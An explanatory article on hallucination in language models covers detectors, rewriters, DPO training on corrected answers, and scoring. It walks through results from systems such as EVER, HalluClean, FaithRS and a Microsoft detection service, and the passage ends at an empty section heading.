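# Chaining hallucination detection, preference-based correction and output scoring in one language model pipeline

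## The three stages and the two places where an error can be corrected

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that its source material does not support. For example, a model may give the wrong year for a bridge's opening in a fluent, confident sentence with no sign of the error. Researchers work on the problem at three stages: detection, which marks suspect statements in an answer; correction, which either repairs the answer or trains the model to make fewer such statements; and scoring, which measures how many hallucinations remain in the final output. Since 2023, a number of systems have chained these stages, using the detector's findings for correction and then scoring the result. The main attraction of chaining is that a detector's output already contains much of what a training set needs. Whether the chain does better than its best single stage depends a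 good deal on what each stage passes to the next.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) include anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would limit the term to confident errors. They would class "I'm not sure, but maybe 1882" as expressed uncertainty, even if 1882 is wrong, because the reader can see from the hedge that the date needs checking. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it this way.

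When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods on two models, the detectors among them flagged answers that admitted uncertainty more often than confident errors. A training stage that used such a detector's output would learn mostly from hedged answers, which are less dangerous than confident errors.

A second distinction runs through the whole subject. *Faithfulness* is the agreement of an answer with the documents in the model's prompt. *Factuality* is its agreement with the world, whatever those documents contain. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a case that separates them. A passage names the previous holder of an office, and the user asks who holds it today. An answer that copies the name from the passage is faithful and false. An answer that gives the newer name, from the model's memory, is true and unfaithful.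 (If the user had asked who held the office according to the document, copying the name would have been right.)

A correction can improve either an answer's faithfulness to the passage or its factual accuracy while damaging the other. Huang's example is context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the passage and raises the probability of the words that the passage makes more likely. If the passage contains a wrong date, this technique may boost that date the most, making the answer more faithful but less accurate.

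### How often current models state falsehoods

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model gets no documents or search tool and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model sorts each answer into correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

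Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026. 79% of its answers are correct, and the difference between the two figures is the share of wrong answers. The top-scoring model of late 2026 therefore answers about 12% of these questions falsely, even though it is told to abstain when unsure. The questions are deliberately hard, and a model with a search tool would presumably do better.

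The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. For Claude Fable 5.2, the published figures imply about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. It gives false answers to at most about four questions in a hundred, but its lower net score means it also gets fewer right.

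One of these measures can improve while another worsens, so reporting only one can mislead. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly on the previous version of the test, against 65.4% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, because it attempted more of the questions it could not answer. The two models' net scores were level.

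### One wrong date, followed through a chain

Outdated and misplaced dates are a common form of the problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure.

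An invented example illustrates the three stages. A user gives a model a short passage about the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge near Edinburgh, and asks when it opened. According to the passage, work began in 1882 and the bridge opened in 1890. The model answers, "The Forth Bridge opened in 1882 and carries trains across the Firth of Forth."

A detector compares the answer with the passage and produces a flag. The flag may only mark the whole answer, or it may give the location of the error (the word "1882"), the reason (the passage gives 1882 as the year work began) and a confidence score, such as 0.9. A rewriter, often another language model, takes the answer, the flag and the passage, and changes 1882 to 1890. Many systems stop after this step, and the user sees only the repaired sentence.

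A longer chain stores the repaired sentence as the *chosen* answer and the original as the *rejected* one. Together with the user's question, they form a preference pair. Developers repeat this for thousands of other questions, then train the model on the pairs so that it becomes more likely to write the chosen kind of answer and less likely to write the rejected kind.

The scorer comes last and counts the errors left in the trained model's answers to new questions. It may be a program with a list of reference answers, a judge model (a language model that grades answers) or a group of people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two measures from a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The first is whether the new model's response contains any error, and the second is whether it repeats the error the user reported. In the bridge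 example, the second measure would catch only a repeat of the wrong year, 1882, while the first would also catch a model that gets the year right but the engineer wrong. OpenAI warns that such conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

### Run-time and training-time correction

The chain corrected the wrong date in two places. The rewriter's repair is a *run-time correction*, which takes seconds and fixes one answer before the user sees it. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the model writes), so if another user asks the same question tomorrow, the model may well write 1882 again, and the detector will have to catch it again. *Training-time correction* changes the weights. It needs a training run, and afterwards it affects every later answer, including those that no detector checks. Lamba and colleagues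 draw nearly the same distinction, using "mitigation" for improving an existing output and "prevention" for changing the data or the training.

The preference pair connects the two places, but only some run-time methods produce one. Huang's review sorts 116 works by what they act on: the evidence in the prompt, the scores of candidate words, the model's internal states, the finished claims, or the decision whether to answer. Only five mainly revise finished claims, while 48 alter internal states. (Huang chose the works with an emphasis on internal states, so these counts don't show how common each approach is in the field.) Revision produces both the error and its correction, which can then be labelled. A method that alters internal states is meant to keep the wrong date from appearing at all, so getting a rejected answer would require running the model again without the intervention.

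Kim and colleagues offer a test that can help decide where to correct an error. They put the question to the model in about ten different wordings that add no information. If some wording brings out the right answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a *confabulation*. The correction methods they re-tested worked far better on semantic illusions. Confabulations were the hardest to correct even with external knowledge, and the researchers think they are likely to need such knowledge or retraining. The Forth Bridge error is probably a semantic illusion, because the right year is in the prompt. Without the passage, a rewriter that draws on the same model's memory may lack the information to correct the date.

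It is less obvious what a model learns from training on the pairs. Hardly any later question will be about the Forth Bridge, so learning the corrected year cannot explain a broad improvement. The model has to change in a more general way, such as by keeping closer to the passage or leaving out a date when there is little evidence for it. These two changes can look the same in an error count, but the second makes the answers less informative.

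### Kinds of detector

Most detectors are one of four kinds. Comparison with a source tests faithfulness by checking each statement against the documents in the prompt. Repeated sampling puts the same question to the model several times and flags statements on which its answers differ. Search-based checking looks for outside evidence on each claim and flags claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing, to estimate whether a statement is a hallucination.

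The detection methods miss different errors. Repeated sampling can reveal that a model is wavering, but Huang points out that agreement alone "supplies no independent witness". If a model writes 1882 in all ten samples, the answer isn't flagged, even if the date is wrong. This happens in confabulation, where Kim and colleagues found signals from inside the model more informative than signals from its output, which favours probes. But developers usually train probes on labelled examples, so any mistakes in the labels carry over to the probe. Search-based checking depends on finding the right page and on that page being correct, and comparison with a source will pass a wrong date whenever the source contains it.

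### The DPO loss

The commonest way to train on preference pairs in these chains is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. An older approach first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. DPO omits the reward model and works on the pairs directly. Training consists of adjusting the weights to lower a number, the loss:

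$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m)\big]$$

$$m = q(y_w) - q(y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training. Dividing the first of these probabilities by the second shows how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer, and the natural logarithm of the result is that answer's log-ratio, $q(y)$. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference,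 and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the training set.

Suppose that during training the log-ratio is +2 for "opened in 1890" and −3 for "opened in 1882". The model then assigns the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does ($e^2$), and the rejected answer about a twentieth ($e^{-3}$). The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.5, its sigmoid is about 0.62, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

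| Case | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin $m$ | $\beta m$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The worked case | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Both answers less probable | −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Worked case with the labels swapped | −3 | +2 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The third case has the same loss as the worked one, although the model is less likely to write the correct sentence than it was before training. This is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. A low loss therefore does not prove that the model now writes 1890.

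In the last case, the detector has made a mistake, so the wrong year is labelled "chosen". The loss is high, and training will lower it by moving the model towards 1882. The formula has no term for truth, so the model can learn about truth from the pairs only through their labels.

Ordinary preference labels are a poor guide to factuality. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of annotators who are asked about the capital of Australia and may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the bare but correct "Canberra". When they trained seven open models with plain DPO, without factuality labels, the hallucination rate rose in five of them, including Qwen2-7B, where it went from 18.2% to 23.8%. This is a good reason to run a hallucination detector before preference training.

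A small repair also gives a cleaner training signal. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The two bridge sentences are identical up to the year, so everything before the year cancels out of the margin, leaving only the year and its effect on the words that follow. If the rewriter had recast the whole sentence, training on the pair would also have taught the model unintended preferences about length and style.

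### Counting flags and counting claims

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences contain a hallucination, and a detector flags 12 sentences, 8 of them correctly. Its *precision* is the share of flags that are correct, 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its *recall* is the share of hallucinations that it flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The four false flags send true sentences to the rewriter, which may introduce errors and put the damaged version into a preference pair as the chosen answer. The two missed hallucinations reach the user uncorrected and produce no preference pair. Precision also depends on the model being checked, and it falls when the same detector is used on a model that hallucinates less often.

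*Factual precision* instead measures the answer, as the share of its checkable claims that evidence supports. Tools such as VeriScore automate this measurement by checking each claim. An answer with ten checkable claims, nine of them supported, has a factual precision of 90%. If the model learns to write only two claims and both are supported, factual precision rises to 100%, but the reader loses seven true claims along with the false one. A gain in factual precision is therefore hard to interpret without the number of claims.

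### What to ask of each system

For every chained system, we need to establish what its builders compared it with and whether the scorer was independent of the detector.

The full system is usually compared with the same model before any training, which is a weak baseline. In experiments by Chaduvula and colleagues, plain DPO with no factuality labels cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 30.2%. If a chained system were tested only against the untrained Qwen3-8B, that whole reduction could be mistaken for an effect of chaining. A better test would compare the full system with run-time repair alone, and with training on preference pairs prepared without a detector.

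A scorer can be more or less independent of the detector. The two can share a model, a source document or a set of labels, and both can miss an error that comes from what they share. Chaduvula and colleagues used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the training answers as factual or hallucinated and again to grade the results. Suppose GPT-4o-mini wrongly dated the opening of the Forth Bridge to 1882. It would label the correct sentence as the hallucination, training would move the other model towards the wrong year, and GPT-4o-mini would then grade the change as an improvement. Chaduvula and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, a benchmark with fixed reference answers, where a mistake by GPT-4o-mini cannot raise the score in this way.

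## Detecting and rewriting without training: a production service, HalluClean and a remote-sensing system

The simplest complete chain has a detector and a rewriter but no training stage. It works even on models whose weights the developer cannot change, and a chain that adds training has to beat it to justify the extra cost. (The developers of RAG-HAT, a trained system from 2024, used a detect-and-regenerate baseline of this kind.)

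### A production service at Microsoft

Microsoft built such a chain for its own language model products. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, which they presented in the industry track of the NAACL conference in 2025. The service tests faithfulness by comparing an answer, usually a summary, with its source document.

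When the team sorted a small sample of real errors by hand, new names and other entities accounted for only 5% of the errors that they could check against the source. Looking only for names and dates in the summary that the document doesn't contain would miss most of these errors, so the team combined three detectors. Named entity recognition picks out names, dates and places, and flags any that the source doesn't support. Natural language inference predicts whether the source supports the summary, contradicts it or does neither. Span-based detection labels each token as inside or outside a hallucinated phrase.

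The Forth Bridge error shows why one detector isn't enough. Entity recognition would probably miss the error, because the year 1882 appears in the passage as the start of construction. The inference model is more likely to catch it, because the passage contradicts the sentence as a whole, and the span detector could mark the year itself.

Gradient boosting then combines the results using many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. The trees take the entities found and the confidence scores of all three detectors, and output a single number, the likelihood that the text contains a hallucination. The operator can then adjust one threshold instead of three. The team trained the trees on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, which also labelled much of the training data for the other two models. In effect, the service imitates GPT-4's judgement at lower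 cost. That judgement was about as good as the human annotators'. In 20 cases where the two disagreed, GPT-4 was wrong in 9 and the annotators in 11. The annotators' mistakes were nearly all missed hallucinations.

Speed was the main reason not to use GPT-4 as the detector. It took 7.9 seconds per call, compared with 1.2 seconds for the inference model and 1.3 for the span detector. The span detector and GPT-4 performed about equally well on 1,400 internal summaries, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 63.7% and 63.1%. Detection has become faster since. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, reports that its detector HaluGate takes 76 to 162 milliseconds, while a GPT-4 judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs one to three cents per request.

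The rewriter is GPT-4, which receives the detectors' findings in its prompt. Wang and colleagues tried two prompts on 200 summaries. With the first, GPT-4 wrote a full analysis and rewrote the whole summary, which fixed 66.0% of hallucinations and took 587 output tokens on average. With the second, it wrote a shorter analysis and rewrote only the faulty sentences, which fixed 44.7% and took 130 tokens. The team preferred the second prompt for its balance of quality and cost, although it fixed about a third fewer hallucinations. GPT-4 also judged which repairs had worked, so these rates may be too high.

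A human labeller checked the pipeline on summaries with 630 key points. The detector flagged 25 points, of which 15 contained hallucinations, a precision of 60%. The rewriter fixed 10 of those 15. Recall is unknown because the labeller verified only the flagged points. The team gives no figure for what the rewriter did to the 10 flagged points that were already correct.

Over a month of live traffic, the service flagged 3.2% of outputs. An earlier version without a rewriter had blocked all flagged outputs. With the rewriter, the block rate fell to 0.58%, so about four in five flagged answers reached the user. Fewer than that may have been repaired, since the rewriting success rate was only "above 50%", as judged by GPT-4 on a sample of the traffic. The block rate mainly measures how often users go without an answer, and the team had set the threshold to keep it low, which meant catching fewer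 hallucinations.

The median delay stayed at about a second. The rewriter added time only to the slowest 2% of requests, where the delay rose from 2.4 to about 7 seconds.

Microsoft also documents a correction feature for customers of its Azure cloud service. In Microsoft's example, the feature changes "SuperWidget v2.1" in a text to v2.2 to match the source.

### HalluClean

The Microsoft service leaves the answering model unchanged but needs trained detectors. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses four prompts to a general-purpose model instead. The model first plans how to check the answer, then carries out the plan step by step, producing a reasoning trace. In response to the third prompt, it uses the trace to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer contains a hallucination. If the verdict is yes, the model revises the answer using a fourth prompt, which includes the trace as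 an explanation of what was wrong.

In one of their examples, the question is which Dutch DJ produced a David Guetta song featuring the singer Bebe Rexha. The original answer gave a different song and credited it to "a Dutch DJ". The trace identified both faults but didn't include the right name, so the revised answer, "Afrojack", must have come from the model's memory. A trace can direct the rewriter to an error without containing the correction.

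Zhao and Zhang tested five tasks: question answering, dialogue, summarisation, self-contradiction, and maths problems with no unique answer, which the revision has to make solvable. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-70B and two DeepSeek models, all old by late-2026 standards. The baseline prompts the same model directly for a verdict and then for a revision.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, the "hallucination reduction rate" on question answering rose from 20.5% to 72.5%. This looks like a large improvement in correction, but nearly all of it comes from detection. Half of the items in each test set contain hallucinations, so one can work out the detector's recall and false alarms from the published F1 and accuracy scores:

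| Task | Faulty items flagged, direct question | Faulty items flagged, HalluClean | Correct items flagged, direct question | Correct items flagged, HalluClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 20.5% | 70.5% | 2% | 37.5% |
| Dialogue | 57.5% | 89% | 25.5% | 50.5% |
| Summarisation | 14.5% | 59.5% | 3% | 21% |
| Maths problems | 42% | 75.5% | 23% | 12.5% |
| Self-contradiction | 30.7% | 87.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% |

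HalluClean's reduction rate equals its recall in every task except question answering, so almost any item that reached the rewriter counted as a success. A stricter success rate counts only revisions that are close in meaning to a reference answer. On question answering, this rate rose only from 12.0% to 25.5%. ChatProtect, an earlier method that also explains before it revises, reached 24.0% while flagging far fewer answers. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, reached 45.5% when asked directly, without HalluClean's planning. HalluClean did better on dialogue, at 83.0% against 74.0% for ChatProtect and 67.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

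The false alarms matter more in ordinary use than in these tests. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, roughly the share that Microsoft's service flagged. At HalluClean's rates for question answering, the detector would flag about 21 of those 30, along with about 364 correct answers. The rewriter would then revise every flagged answer. Zhao and Zhang's revision measures cover only the faulty items, so they don't show how many correct answers the rewriter would spoil.

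A false alarm also comes with a plausible explanation. Zhao and Zhang show one failure where the question is which of Lindsey Stirling's videos had 1.3 million views after one day. The trace gives the video's current total of over 280 million views as the reason to reject the answer, but that total has no bearing on its first day. A rewriter that follows this trace will look for an error that isn't there.

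When Zhao and Zhang added background documents to the question-answering prompts, F1 rose from 67.8% to 80.4%. The implied recall hardly changed, but false alarms fell from 37.5% to about 8%.

It is unclear whether the trace itself improves the revision, because the ablation covers only detection and no experiment gives the rewriter the same flags without the trace. In detection, adding a task description raised F1 on question answering from 33.5% to 39.3%, and then adding the planned reasoning raised it to 67.8%. On summarisation, the task description alone produced most of the gain.

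### A structured diagnosis for satellite and aerial images

HalluClean's trace is free text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, train a small detector to fill in fixed fields instead. Their system, FaithRS, answers questions about satellite and aerial images, where objects are tiny and models often describe things that aren't there. In one of their examples, a model reports a swing-like structure with a triangular roof in an area with no such object. A diagnosis of that error might look like this (the wording of the entries is invented):

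| Field | Entry | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Hallucination present | Choice of revision, reward |
| Category | Factual | Reward |
| Type | Nonexistent object | Reward, revision prompt |
| Cause | Mistook a shadow for a structure | Revision prompt |
| Evidence | The area is bare ground | Revision prompt |
| Justification | No roof or seat is visible | Revision prompt |

A "safe gate" then selects one of three actions. If the detector finds no hallucination, the response stays as it is. If it finds one and the final answer is wrong, the model revises both its reasoning and its answer. If the answer is right but the reasoning contains a hallucination, the model revises only the reasoning. This last action protects correct answers from needless rewriting, which HalluClean does not do.

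However, FaithRS is only partly a run-time system. Liu and colleagues use the two rounds to train the answering model by online reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for fewer hallucinations after revision. The gate and the detector both receive the reference answer, and one revision prompt includes a statement that the model's previous answer matches the ground truth. Users' questions don't come with reference answers, so the gate cannot work in this form outside training or testing.

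Average scores on four benchmarks rose by 11.6 points for the smallest model, 5.9 for the middle one and 3.3 for the largest, though the largest model's score on one benchmark fell from 62.1 to 57.5. Removing the self-reflection step lowered the smallest model's score by 3.5 points and the middle one's by 7.5, which left the middle one below its untrained starting point. The second round therefore helps, but because the experiment removes all of it, the results don't show how much of the effect comes from the detailed diagnosis and how much from a bare "yes, there is a hallucination".

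A separate experiment on the detector showed no sign that explaining improves the yes-or-no decision. All seven configurations that involved the explanatory fields had F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.88, below the baseline's 0.90.

The same group's *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a method that needs no training and no second draft. RADAR uses the model's own attention to find the part of the image that matters, then gives the model an enlarged crop of that part before it answers. Accuracy rose by 2% to 4% and hallucinations fell by about 10%. When errors come from perceiving the image poorly, preventing them this way may be simpler than diagnosing them.

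### What an explanation adds to a flag

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests how the feedback given to a rewriter affects its revisions, which the HalluClean and FaithRS experiments do not. It used one detector to find faulty summaries, then gave the rewriter either only a general instruction to improve factual consistency or a critique with the location of each error, the reason it was wrong and a suggested fix. GPT-4 scored each summary before and after revision.

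With a fine-tuned Llama 3 model as the rewriter, the critique raised the share of improved summaries from 9% to 17% on one dataset and from 3% to 14% on another. With GPT-4 as the rewriter, it made almost no difference (19% to 21%, and 19% to 18%), presumably because a strong model can find the error without a critique once it knows there is one. The Llama critic was also trained on GPT-4's critiques, so some of the smaller model's gain may come from GPT-4's knowledge, passed on through the critique.

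Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, made a finer comparison on questions about images, leaving the answering model's weights unchanged. After four rounds of feedback, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B depended on the kind of feedback as follows:

| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| A general warning that the answer may be wrong | 76.8% |
| Faulty phrases marked, with instructions to correct them | 77.6% |
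| The same, with the type of each error | 79.4% |
| The same, with a full explanation | 81.2% |

Every added detail helped, but the general warning alone accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. Because this benchmark draws on the same eight sources as the detector's training data, Jin and colleagues also used an outside test, AMBER. There, the general warning raised the share of Qwen's responses with a hallucination from 54.2% to 64.4%, and the full explanation lowered it only slightly, to 52.9%. The explanation helped a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, much more, lowering its share from 33.3% to 20.5%, while the warning had no effect on that model.

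Detailed feedback therefore seems worth producing mainly when the rewriter is weak. With a strong rewriter, it may help mainly by preventing the needless changes that a vague warning can cause.

### What run-time repair cannot do

Microsoft's service doesn't change the model's weights, so it will keep sending about 3% of outputs to the rewriter as long as the model and the traffic stay the same.

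Checking also adds computation to every answer, including the correct ones. HalluClean needs three prompts to clear an answer and a fourth to revise it. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) reports that detect-then-correct methods for image models usually need three to five model calls in sequence. Microsoft reduced the computation by running small detectors on every output and calling GPT-4 only for flagged ones, which works well only if few outputs are flagged.

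Checking also conflicts with streaming, in which a chatbot displays each word as the model writes it. If the service checks the answer at the end, it must either hold back the whole answer or show the user any errors, such as a wrong date, and correct them afterwards. Checking each sentence before the model writes the next, as the EVER system does, shortens the wait but doesn't remove it.

Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* (2026) describes a system that puts the detector inside the generation loop, so that it can act on each token before the user sees it. A simple detector for numbers cut numeric hallucinations by more than 60% on every model tested and added little delay. The learned detector achieved a significant reduction (26.6%) on only one model, whose tokenizer matched that of Llama 3.1.

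## EVER: checking each sentence, then training on the repairs

HalluClean and Microsoft's service use each repair once, for the user who asked. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) describes an early system that also trained the model on its repairs. EVER, short for Real-Time Verification and Rectification, checks each sentence before the model writes the next one. Kang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are long out of date, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing methods.

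### The loop, on a gymnast's biography

Kang and colleagues illustrate the loop with a biography of the gymnast Shin Jea-hwan. One language model carries out every step, with a different prompt for each.

1. The model writes a sentence. It describes Shin as an artistic gymnast, born on November 2, 1998, and raised by travelling circus performers.
2. The model lists the concepts in the sentence that could be wrong, which here are the profession, the date and the circus family.
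3. It turns each concept into a yes/no question, such as "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?"
4. It labels each concept True, False or Not Enough Information, after writing out its reasoning. The evidence comes either from a search or from the model's own memory.
5. If any label is False or Not Enough Information, the model changes the sentence. Suppose the search results give a different birth date. The label is then False, and the model revises the date to match. If the results don't mention a circus family, the label is Not Enough Information, and the model rewrites the whole sentence.
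6. The model checks the new sentence in the same way. If it still lacks evidence for something, EVER marks the sentence "not sure" in a long text, or declines to answer if the user asked a short question.

One round of repair is usually enough. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, allowing up to four rounds raised or lowered the score by at most about a point.

"Not Enough Information" is a much weaker finding than "False". People who examined 300 of these labels found that in 65% of cases the evidence didn't address the point at all. Another 15% needed a further inference, 9% were matters of opinion, and 11% were labelling mistakes. So some of the statements EVER rewrites for lack of evidence are probably true but obscure.

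### Errors that build on earlier errors

A model can correct errors using the same memory that produced them, partly because EVER asks each question in a fresh prompt, without the biography. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) describe how a model can commit to a wrong answer and then make further false statements consistent with it, which they call *snowballing*. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number, it wrongly answered no and justified the answer by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. When they asked separately, GPT-4 correctly rejected 13 as a factor. Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications in a separate session, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

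Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that biographies from each of the three systems they studied also get less accurate as they go on. They suggest that errors may spread, or that models may put well-documented facts such as nationality first and obscure ones later.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of earlier errors from that of length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt, and planted wrong totals in the history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not. The experiment shows that models can build on their errors, but because the task required no factual recall, it doesn't show how often this happens in a biography.

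More recent models have the problem too. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong solutions into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier answer. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in maths and 40% in coding.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for factual text. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable depends on using this relative measure. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 29% of the time in the larger model and 74% in the smallest. The ratios imply rates of about 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim. The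 larger model had the lower rate in both situations, but its rate rose more after an unsupported claim.

Chakrabarti also ran semantic entropy, a detector that samples the model repeatedly and measures how much the samples differ in meaning. Its scores were 28% to 34% lower for follow-on errors than for the first error in a run. This kind of detector is therefore most likely to catch the first error, which is a good argument for checking early. There is also some evidence that a correction helps the text after it. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), inserting corrections mid-answer accounts for 35 points of a 58% reduction in hallucinations.

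### Scores on 183 biographies

Kang and colleagues evaluated EVER with FActScore, a test of factual precision by Min and colleagues. FActScore splits a biography into short statements with one fact each and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The biographies cover 183 people, from famous to obscure.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36.8 | 40.3 | 71.8 |
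| EVER, checking from memory | 46.7 | 47.5 | 75.2 |
| RARR (searches, then edits the finished text) | 37.8 | 41.5 | 74.3 |
| EVER, searching only for the checks | 76.9 | 79.5 | 94.5 |
| Retrieval before writing, no checks | 79.4 | 79.9 | 92.7 |
| EVER, with retrieval before writing and for the checks | 86.4 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

Checking from memory raised the smallest model's score by about 10 points. Retrieval before writing raised it far more, to 79.4, with no detector or rewriter. Adding EVER to retrieval raised the score to 86.4, reducing the share of unsupported facts by about a third, from 20.6% to 13.6%.

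It is harder to say how much of this comes from checking sentence by sentence. EVER beat RARR by a wide margin, but the two differ in many ways besides timing. Chain-of-verification is a closer comparison. It drafts a whole answer, checks it by having the model answer questions from memory, and then revises it. On the older Llama 65B, it scored 71.4 and EVER scored 72.9. Running EVER's own checks on finished biographies would have isolated the effect of timing, but Kang and colleagues didn't do this.

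The scorer is also not fully independent. It used ChatGPT to compare statements with Wikipedia, so in the GPT-3.5 Turbo column, closely related models wrote, checked, repaired and graded the text. EVER's searches probably returned many of the same Wikipedia pages that the scorer used. FActScore also measures only precision, so it doesn't penalize deleting an obscure but true statement.

Short questions show that trade-off more clearly, because the number of refusals is known. In one test on trivia questions from TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo was given search results and told to say when it could not answer. It declined 10.0% of the questions and got 81.3% of the others right. With EVER, it declined 4.0% and got 84.9% of the others right.

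The checks are slow, however. A biography from GPT-3.5 Turbo took 115 to 196 seconds, depending on the version of EVER. A model trained on the repairs could avoid this delay.

### Training on the repairs

For the second half of the paper, Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was a biography written with EVER and the rejected answer was one of 20 ordinary drafts about the same person. The two were separate texts rather than one text before and after repair, so they could also differ in length, style and choice of facts.

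The trained models then wrote biographies of the 183 test subjects:

| Source of the training pairs | FActScore |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.8 |
| FactTune-FS (the model's own drafts, ranked by FActScore) | 45.4 |
| EVER, checking from memory | 47.3 |
| Retrieval before writing, no checks | 50.2 |
| EVER, searching only for the checks | 52.8 |
| EVER, with retrieval before writing and for the checks | 53.9 |

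Of the full 17.1-point gain, 13.4 points came from training on pairs made without a detector, with retrieval-based biographies as the chosen answers. EVER's checks added the other 3.7 points, a modest difference for a test with 183 biographies and no reported margin of error. The table also doesn't show whether the trained models wrote fewer facts.

Searching only to check sentences scored slightly below plain retrieval at run time (76.9 against 79.4), yet surprisingly it produced better training pairs. Perhaps this is because a draft from the model's own memory, once corrected, contains fewer facts that the model could not have known, and training on unfamiliar facts may partly teach a model to guess.

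Without retrieval, training worked as well as the loop. The trained model scored 47.3, and the untrained model with checks from memory scored 46.7. With retrieval, the loop scored 86.4 and the trained model only 53.9. That gap makes sense if the training biographies were about other people, since the model can't learn facts it lacks, such as a particular gymnast's birth date, from them.

Kang and colleagues report no result for the trained model with the checking loop switched on. Their experiments test two uses of the same repairs separately, so they don't show whether using both would beat the loop alone.

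The loop may still be needed, because EVER's training prompts contain no earlier mistakes and so give the model no practice at recovering from one. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did not stop models from repeating errors already in the conversation. Planting mistakes in the training prompts improved results by 34% to 35% over ordinary DPO.

### Factuality tuning combined with DoLa

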